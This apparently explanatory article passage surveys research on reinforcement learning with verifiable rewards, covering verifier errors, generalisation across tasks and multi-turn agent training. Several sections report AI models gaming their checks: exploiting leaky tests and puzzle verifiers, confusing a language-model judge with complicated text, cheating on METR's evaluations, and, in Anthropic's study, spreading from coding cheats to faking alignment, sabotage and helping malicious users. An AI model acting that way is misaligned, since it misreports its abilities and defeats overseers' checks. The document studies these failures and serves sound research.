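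The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, scored with the larger suite, the model trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, and Zhang estimates that the gap is probably no more than 0.75 points. Of the rewards given to code that failed the larger suite, nearly half went to code with real bugs. The rest were not confirmed errors, because the larger suite also has faults.

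The rate of accepted wrong answers was near its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow. The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have kept the model's existing mistakes without teaching it to exploit weak tests. This is good evidence that a verifier that accepts some wrong answers doesn't always cause over-optimisation, even without a KL penalty. Two other models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, but Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

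Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the outcome gets worse. The reward is the share of responses that pass, whether they are correct or not. Call this share *p*, and let *q* be the fraction of passing responses that are wrong. The model's true accuracy is then *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50% to 70% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up by 20 points but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%. In general, accuracy falls when the loss from a growing *q* exceeds the gain from a growing *p*:

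$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

Wrong answers that pass contribute to the gradient in proportion to *q*, so the more common they are, the more strongly training can reinforce them. Whether *q* grows also depends on how much an update that favours correct answers changes the probability of wrong answers that pass. This may be one reason Zhang saw no growth.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. Two versions of a task can share a verifier that accepts only correct answers in one version but some wrong answers in the other. The prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both, so no analysis of them can show which version the model is training on. Regularisation, such as a KL penalty, can't guarantee a fix because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

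Information from outside the verifier can help. Moya and colleagues checked whether some accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust the updates. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose and correctness fell without these checks, and the adjustment reversed this trend. Their theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but the SWE-bench audits show that unit tests often reject correct ones.

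### Checks that cover only part of the task

A verifier can perform its check correctly and still reward the wrong skill. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with puzzles about trains. The model gets descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train. A response that only lists the eastbound trains also passes, though it contains no rule.

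Helff and colleagues expose such responses by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works because the red car is still red, but a list of the old names fails. They also trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. With the original check as the reward, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the renamed check was the reward.

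They also tested finished models. GPT-5-mini gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models without RLVR, including GPT-4.5, gave none. The models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the training experiment is better evidence that the verifier caused the shortcut. That experiment covers only one kind of puzzle.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the same effect with an exact standard. Their model, which has 4 billion parameters, had to explain why a software policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that decided the case, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter in each one. The exact score falls if an explanation omits a deciding feature or adds an irrelevant one. The team trained the model for 150 steps on this score and on weaker checks. Before training,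 its exact score was 0.731.

| What the reward checks | Final score on that check | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the cited features include the deciding ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Neither check in the middle rows penalises irrelevant features, and both models learned to cite more of them. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three decided the case. In the last row, by contrast, nearly every response already stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no signal. The small drop in the true score there is within the margin of error.

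Checking whether the cited features determine the decision also did harm in all ten replication runs, significantly in seven, but the size of the drop varied too much for the exact figure to be very informative. The damage may have been larger than with Zhang's leaky tests because this check, unlike those tests, had a single weakness that the model could exploit in every response.

A narrow check can also leave errors that are hard to see. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and rewarded only accuracy. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training removed about 53% of the errors on questions where people easily spot a false claim, but only 23% on questions where people tend to miss it. A larger share of the remaining errors would therefore escape a human reader. This isn't over-optimisation, because accuracy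 improved on both kinds of question. Penalising errors more heavily on the questions where people tend to miss them raised accuracy on those questions from 44% to 54%.

### When a language model is the verifier

Model-based verifiers bring back a learned component, and the harm this does seems to depend largely on the verifier's quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers with a panel of reference models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel in 76% to 82% of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B in 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave the model being trained rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, its scores and the panel's rose together.

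Even the stronger judge made errors. The panel disagreed with 15% to 21% of the credit the judge newly gave during training on medical questions, and with 19% to 28% on science questions. These rates did not increase as training continued, so the policy doesn't seem to have become better at exploiting the judge's mistakes. The panel's members are also language models, so the comparison would miss any errors they share with the judge.

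The *Gaia2* paper (2026), on a benchmark for agents, describes a policy that exploited a judge more directly. During RL, the agent learned to add complicated text that confused the model judging its work into passing failed attempts. An added check on the output's style stopped this. In contrast, Arunkumar and colleagues trained against a language-model judge and found no harm, probably because its errors rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher.

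### What cheating does to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

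One mitigation was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that has permission doesn't. The method leaves the verifier's errors in place, so it can't make the trained model better at the task. Preventing the cheating also worked against the spread of bad behaviour, as did using a more varied set of RLHF prompts.

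These results may not apply to every verifier error. Zhang notes that the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests looked like honest attempts. Zhang suggests that the wider effects depend on the model treating its behaviour as cheating, but the experiment didn't test this.

Strong models still cheat in evaluations. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

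| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. The result does show that a strong model may still satisfy a check without doing the task, and that such cases can change the estimate of its abilities by a factor of more than 20. It doesn't show that RLVR caused the cheating, and METR thinks prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat.

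### Which checks hold up

Checks of exact answers come closest to Lambert's claim. They make the final answer reliable but leave the reasoning unchecked.

Formal proofs close that gap because a program checks every step. The translation can still be wrong, since the formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. This argument is based on how proof checkers work, and a model could still find a bug in one during training.

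Test suites vary widely, but developers can examine them before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately awkward inputs to see whether it makes mistakes. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, this method requires a second, better suite, which a developer could use as the reward instead.

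The usual reason for dropping the KL penalty does not apply to a model-based verifier, because the verifier can become less accurate as the policy changes, just as a reward model can. A reference answer or a rubric narrows what the verifier has to decide, but the developer still has to check its outputs against an independent standard throughout training.

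## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can only reward tasks that it can check. Developers train on those tasks in the hope that the model will also improve elsewhere. A model trained on competition mathematics might solve new competition problems, write better code, or give better advice on wording a difficult email. These are three kinds of generalisation: to new prompts of the same kind, to other checkable subjects, and to open-ended requests. A model can manage one and fail at the others. (Bad habits can carry over too, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks.)

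### New levels of the same game

Classical RL researchers could often ignore this question because they usually trained and tested a program on the same task, such as playing *Breakout*. The question matters more for chatbots because people ask them about almost anything, including subjects that no verifier covered in training.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) showed that testing on the training game had also hidden a weakness. The paper introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs past deadly obstacles to reach a coin, the only reward, at the far end of the level. A computer generates the levels, so there are almost always new ones to test on.

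Nine agents trained with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight used fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in total. Agents with fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best. Larger networks narrowed the gap, as did standard techniques from supervised learning, such as altering the images during training. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of those techniques.

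The same group later built Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). According to *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent is usually trained on the first 200 levels of a game and then tested on levels from the game's full range. This is like testing a language model on new prompts of the same kind as its training prompts. It doesn't test whether skill at one game helps with another.

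### A guarantee for new problems

Some studies have found that gains from RLVR carry over poorly even to new problems in the same subject. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower limit on a trained model's accuracy on such problems. Let *R̂* be its measured accuracy on *m* training problems, with *n* responses to each, and let *C* be the number of bits needed to store everything that training changed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy *R* on new problems from the same source satisfies

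$$R\;\ge\;\hat R-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*C* matters because *C* bits can describe at most 2^*C* different updates. With fewer possible updates, it is less likely that one fits the training problems by luck.

An ordinary training run changes far too many numbers for this formula to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with RLVR, then used on-policy distillation to transfer its skill to a copy in which only 3,984 numbers could change. They then rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole update fits into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

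With 456,285 maths problems, 64 responses per problem and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points. Another 2.2 points come off because accuracy is measured on a sample of 4,096 problems. An ordinary update takes about 15,000 times as many bits on average, so the formula would subtract more than 100 points and guarantee nothing.

Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy, but still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. So RLVR can produce gains that aren't just memorised answers, at least with hundreds of thousands of training problems. The guarantee covers the compressed model, which kept 84% to 97% of the original's accuracy. The proof also assumes that the training problems are a fresh sample, independent of the base model, so the guarantee would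 not strictly hold if pretraining had included some of them.

### When the rules change

A harder test keeps the task but changes its rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the model combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, finding a route through a city, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with directions such as "left".

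The experiments started from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. One copy was then trained with RL and another with more supervised fine-tuning, using equal compute. Both tasks had text and image versions, and the image versions also allowed tests with a different card colour or in other cities. The table shows percentages. The rows with new directions count correct steps rather than completed routes.

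| Test | Before | After RL | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Routes in text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Routes in images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Routes in images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score, while fine-tuning lowered every one. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably occurred because the fine-tuned model kept answering "north" when the task now required "left". But RL's gains with the new card values were small and depended on a feature that ordinary RLVR lacks. After a wrong answer, the verifier's feedback identified the error and the model could try again. RL raised accuracy under the new card values by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with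 a single attempt.

RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without fine-tuning beforehand, the model's answers were so unstructured that every RL run failed. After too much fine-tuning, RL could not restore the ability to follow the new rule. The contrast in the paper's title therefore describes results between these extremes, on variants of two tasks. The experiments don't test whether skill carries over to an unrelated task, such as from the card game to chemistry.

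### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) directly tested whether skill in maths transfers to other subjects. Among more than 20 published reasoning models, most of those that did well in maths had not improved elsewhere, though models trained with RL transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Because these models also differ in size and data, the researchers then ran a controlled comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the other trained with GRPO on the answers alone.

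| Test | Before | Fine-tuned on solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
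| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on every test in the table, including programming, though it had trained only on maths. The fine-tuned model improved on science and planning but got worse on the other non-maths tests. One likely reason is that RL trains on the model's own responses, so the model changes less. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model chose 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 158 for the fine-tuned model. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which help in a long calculation but not in an email.

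Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3% is far below what random guessing would score. Most likely, the test program couldn't parse the fine-tuned model's answers. The low starting scores on CoQA and ACPBench may have a similar cause.

They also distort the summary measure. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in maths. For tasks that need little reasoning, the RL model's result is 29%. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as a 182% gain and accounts for almost nine tenths of that result. Without CoQA, the result would be about 5%.

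The comparison also changes the source of the training text as well as the training method, because fine-tuning used another model's text while RL used the model's own. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training data and tries to make fine-tuned vision-language models generalize as well as RL-trained ones by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also notes that small models can learn to reason better from a stronger model's solutions than from RL. So the results in the table are good evidence that RL on maths does little harm to performance on other tasks, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning must do more harm.

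Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four compressed models on the other three subjects. After subtracting a margin for sampling error, nine of the twelve combinations beat the base model. Maths training improved scores in all three other subjects, including a 25.9-point gain in general knowledge, while training on database queries lowered maths scores by 4.0 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that maths teaches widely useful reasoning. A shared answer format could partly explain the results, since maths and general-knowledge answers must both appear in a box, although general-knowledge training teaches the same format and didn't clearly improve maths.

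### One problem about a sail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the model has to use the pressure in one case to find the wind speed in another. They filled every batch with copies of this problem, so each step used 1,024 responses to it.

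Training on this problem alone, or on a second one alone, produced gains on maths close to those from a set of 1,209 problems that included both. The better of the two raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as the full set did. It raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%, against 35.9% with the full set. The second problem also raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 lowered it to 42.2%.

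The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem. It could already do every step except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.7). The stored answer is 12.8, so the verifier checked for the less accurate value. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its responses and 12.8 in 6.3%.

The model soon solved its one training problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Late in training, its written working on that problem turned into unreadable text in several languages, while its answers to test problems stayed clear and mostly as accurate as before. The CoinRun agent had to learn the game from its training levels, so 100 levels were far too few. A pretrained model seems to need the training problem mainly to practise what it can already do.

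The model is partly practising the answer format. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to format, both for some single problems and for the full set, though training on the sail problem brought further gains. When they trained the model without a reward, using only a term that favours more varied output, its MATH-500 score rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from the best single problem.

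Wang and colleagues saw similar effects with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the effects don't seem to be peculiar to Qwen, the model family that also improved with random rewards. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. If one problem can do this, a higher chemistry score after maths training doesn't show that the model applied something it learned in maths, because training may instead have made abilities from pretraining easier to use in both subjects.

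### Prompts or reward?

None of these experiments measures the quality of an answer to an open-ended request. RLHF trains models directly on such requests, but it usually differs from RLVR in both its prompts and its reward, so comparing the two methods doesn't show whether the prompts or the reward matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts and the reward separately.

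The main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, used 5,000 prompts and trained for 60 rounds of sampling and updating with the same PPO settings. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that never saw a reference answer. For web questions, the verifier was a small language model.

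| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
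| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH-500, neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference. Training on chat prompts with a reward model gave a score of 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for maths prompts with a verifier. That 0.6-point gap is too small to be meaningful, because the MATH-500 score changed by 2.0 points when Yin and colleagues repeated one of the runs with a different random seed. The maths verifier kept a small lead on the harder AIME problems.

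On AlpacaEval 2, the same two runs were 31.3 points apart. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on maths prompts added 4.4 points, and then replacing the maths prompts with chat prompts added 26.9. Changing the reward had a larger effect on web prompts (12.7 points), probably because those questions leave more room for good and bad explanations. So in this experiment, the prompts account for most of the difference between RLVR and RLHF. However, the experiment could not test chat prompts with this kind of verifier, because chat requests have no reference answers.

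In Yin and colleagues' table, training the base model on maths with a verifier raised its score from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.5% to 64.2% on Arena-Hard. For this model, the results don't support their conclusion that gains on open-ended tasks "require a reward model". Much of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer, since 25.6% of the model's Arena-Hard responses ran into the length limit before training and only 3.2% did afterwards.

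Their runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fit this explanation. That model had already learned to answer requests, and training it on maths with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by only 2.5 points and its Arena-Hard score by 1.2. Training it on chat prompts with a reward model raised the same scores by 14.3 and 19.9. For a model that can already hold a conversation, learning maths from a verifier seems to do little for open-ended answers.

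### How chat requests could improve maths

The maths result is more surprising than the chat result. The reward model may score correct reasoning higher, as Yin and colleagues suggest. If so, training on its scores includes an imperfect check of correctness, even without a reference answer. About 4.4% of the chat prompts, or roughly 220, were on maths or statistics, and these may also have helped, since Wang and colleagues got large gains from one problem.

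The gain may also come partly from better habits. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while format errors were rare throughout, so Yin and colleagues say the model's reasoning improved. But they counted responses that kept repeating a phrase or only restated the problem as reasoning errors. A model that merely stopped doing this would also appear to reason better.

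The main pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and for two smaller reward models. Because a language model judged the open-ended answers, the researchers repeated the comparison with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model still led the maths-trained one on AlpacaEval 2, by 21.9% to 8.9%, but the gap shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. The lead remained after corrections for length and style, so longer answers don't explain it.

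The runs were short, and responses were limited to 3,072 tokens. The AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising at the end, and the runs had no KL penalty, so longer training could eventually over-optimise the reward model. Over thousands of steps, training with a verifier might also improve maths more than training with the other rewards, once the model has learned the habits it can get from any of them.

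The order in which the two rewards are used affects the results. Training on maths with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2% on MATH-500, 80.3% on Arena-Hard and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The reverse order scored 80.4%, 80.2% and 52.2%. Both sequences used twice as much training as the runs in the table, so these results don't show that two stages are more efficient than one.

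### Where the studies disagree

Huan and colleagues report that RL on maths improves performance even on tasks that need little reasoning, while Yin and colleagues find that it leaves open-ended answers far behind. Most of this disagreement comes from the tests. CoQA and HaluEval have short correct answers, and a program can check whether a model followed the instructions in IFEval. None of the three measures whether an explanation is clear or advice is useful. On IFEval, the closest of them to what a chatbot does, Huan and colleagues' RL model gained only 0.8 points.

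The studies also use different baselines. When Chu and colleagues or Huan and colleagues say that RL generalises, they mainly compare it with fine-tuning, which often made their models worse. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 5,000 maths solutions also lowered the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations lowered it to 46.2%. RL can look very good next to such results even if it adds little to the starting model.

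The starting model may matter most. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, maths training with a verifier added 8.2 points on MATH-500 for the Qwen base model but only 3.2 for the Llama model. The gap could come from differences between the two model families, such as their pretraining data. It could also arise because the Llama model had already had instruction training, which leaves fewer easy gains from formatting and finishing answers. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the models differ in both ways.

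## What changes when the language model acts over many turns?

In most of the training described so far, the model gives one response and stops. A model that repairs software or searches the web has to act, look at the result and act again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses this feedback to adapt. It divides a language-model agent into the model and a harness, the program that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results.

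*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search query, and the tool's output becomes the next observation. The model does not write that output and cannot fully predict it, so new information now arrives during the episode, as in the game where the coins land one at a time.

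### A state the model sees only in part

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the policy receives an observation instead of the full state. The observation depends on the state but may leave most of it out. For a model that repairs software, the state includes every file, the installed packages and the running programs, while the observation is only the text that the last command printed.

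Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use this model to separate agents from single-turn training. For an agent, the state *s*ₜ changes after each action *a*ₜ according to transition probabilities *P*, and the agent sees only the observation *o*ₜ. One observation rarely contains everything the agent has learned, so the policy usually works from the history *h*ₜ, which consists of the goal *g* and all observations and actions so far. The probability of an episode is then

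$$\Pr(\tau\mid g)=\mu(s_1\mid g)\;\pi(a_1\mid h_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid h_2)\,P(s_3\mid s_2,a_2)\cdots$$

Within a turn, each token still only extends the text, but between turns the factor *P* depends on the environment.

This matters even when the environment isn't random. A program usually prints the same output each time it runs on the same files, so for any one repository, some fixed list of commands would repair the bug. But the model can't work out that list from the bug report because it hasn't seen the files.

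A policy can do better when part of the history is left out of its input, as in Yuan and Xie's puzzles. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tests this on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Replacing all but the five most recent tool results with a short note raised the score from 55.3% to 62.0%, with no change to the model's weights. Unlike in the puzzles, though, the omitted results can contain something the policy needs later.

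### Repairing a price parser

Suppose an online shop has a function that turns text into a price, and someone reports a bug: it turns "1,200" into 1.2. The function replaces every comma with a decimal point, which is right for European prices such as "3,50" but wrong when the comma separates thousands. The agent starts with only the bug report and works as follows.

| Turn | Action | Change in the files | What the agent observes | Reward |
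|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the file with the function | None | The code, including the comma rule | 0 |
| 2 | Edit the function to delete all commas | "1,200" now gives 1200, but "3,50" gives 350 | A message that the edit succeeded | 0 |
| 3 | Run the tests | None | An error: expected 3.5, got 350 | 0 |
| 4 | Delete a comma only if exactly three digits follow | Both prices now come out right | A message that the edit succeeded | 0 |
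| 5 | Run the tests again | None | All tests pass | 0 |
| 6 | Submit the patch | None | The episode ends | 1 |

Turns 1, 3 and 5 don't change the code but are useful for what the agent learns from them. The error message in turn 3 lets the agent correct the mistake it made in turn 2. A model that had to write the whole patch in one response would have submitted that mistake.

The final reward comes from a verifier. *GLM-5* describes more than 10,000 software environments with two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once it is correctly patched, while pass-to-pass tests check that what already worked still works. In this example, "1,200" is a fail-to-pass test and "3,50" is a pass-to-pass test. The first edit would have fixed the reported bug but received no reward, because it would have failed the pass-to-pass test.

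The policy gradient has the same form as for CartPole, except that each action *a*ₜ contains all the tokens the model writes in that turn, including its reasoning. The error message is part of the history *h*₄, so it influences the next action, but the update has no term for the message. GLM-5's developers therefore compute the loss only on tokens the model generated. If they included the environment's text, successful episodes would also train the model to write its own test output.

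### Which turn gets the credit?

GLM-5's stated objective for agent training subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's reward, as GRPO does. If half the attempts at the price parser succeed, every token in the successful episode gets an advantage of +0.5, including the tokens of the mistaken edit in turn 2. Single responses have the same credit assignment problem, but an agent's episode can contain dozens of turns, and the environment may cause some of the difference between a good and a bad outcome.

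In 2025, Feng, Xue and colleagues introduced Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which compares individual turns without a value network. It keeps GRPO's comparison of whole episodes, but when several attempts at a task pass through the same state, it also compares what happened after the different actions taken there.

Suppose a model attempts a household task three times, and each time it reaches the kitchen with an apple that has to go into the fridge. In the first attempt it succeeds 2 steps later, in the second it wanders and succeeds 12 steps later, and in the third it fails. In its published settings, GiGPO multiplies the final reward by 0.95 for each step, so the three returns are 0.90, 0.54 and 0. Subtracting their average of 0.48 gives the actions the model took from that point advantages of +0.42, +0.06 and −0.48, before any rescaling. Without the discount, the 2-step and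 12-step routes would get the same credit.

GiGPO outperformed GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by more than 9 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This is good evidence that assigning credit to individual turns helps when attempts often return to the same situation. Two attempts at a software repair seldom have exactly the same files and observation, so there are fewer turns to compare.

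Another way to evaluate a turn is to try a different action and compare what follows. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) applies this to on-policy distillation for agents, where the action a teacher model suggests may not suit the student. At a selected turn, the teacher writes an alternative to the student's action. A frozen copy of the student then continues from each action for three turns. Comparing the two continuations shows whether the student can make use of the teacher's action. VinePPO's continuations serve a similar purpose within a single response, but they run until the answer is complete.

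Some agent training, including GiGPO's, does use a discount below 1. Zhang and colleagues' general objective for agents also requires a discount γ strictly between 0 and 1, but GLM-5's stated objective contains none. A discount's effect depends on its size and on whether it applies per turn or per token. At 0.95 per turn, the first action in a successful 50-turn episode still gets credit for about 8% of the final reward. At 0.95 per token, a reward would lose more than 99% of its weight within 100 tokens, which may be less than one turn.

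### Different words, same button

An agent has to find out what its environment does as well as what to write, and varied text doesn't guarantee varied actions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a phone app. The task is to create a note whose name ends in ".txt", but the app defaults to ".md", and the agent has to open a menu next to the file name to change it. When the researchers sampled 16 actions from an ordinary policy, its taps landed at slightly different places on the file name, where none could change the ending.

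Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE) makes the model write a short strategy before each action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one, so the strategies vary but the model carries them out with less randomness. In some training attempts, the model also receives strategies from earlier attempts at the task. It must either criticise a failed strategy and propose a different one, or build on a successful one. In the phone example, the strategies led to taps on several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu.

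Szot and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in four environments and then tested them on new tasks. Each episode ended with a reward of 1 if the model had completed the task and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

| Environment | Before RL | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with program output after each attempt | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
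| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Household tasks | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Calling tools in simulated apps | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

All the RL methods compared here asked the model for a strategy, so SGE's lead comes from the mixed temperatures and the use of earlier strategies. The phone and tool tests have only 30 and 57 tasks, but SGE led in all four environments by at least 7 points.

The training results bear on whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On the 606 programming problems used for training, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best of the other RL methods reached 64% in a single attempt and never exceeded that 69%, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for single responses. SGE reached 73%, so it solved at least about 24 problems that the starting model had failed in all 2,048 attempts.

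SGE has this advantage partly because it could learn from failed strategies and the error messages their programs produced, whereas the starting model's 2,048 attempts were independent. In a separate test on very hard programming problems, removing the failed strategies hurt performance more than removing the successful ones.

SGE also depends on what the model can already do. A model with 600 million parameters stayed close to 0% with or without SGE, while models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved. Writing a strategy before every action also takes extra time in training and in use.

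### Environments that are slow or can't go back

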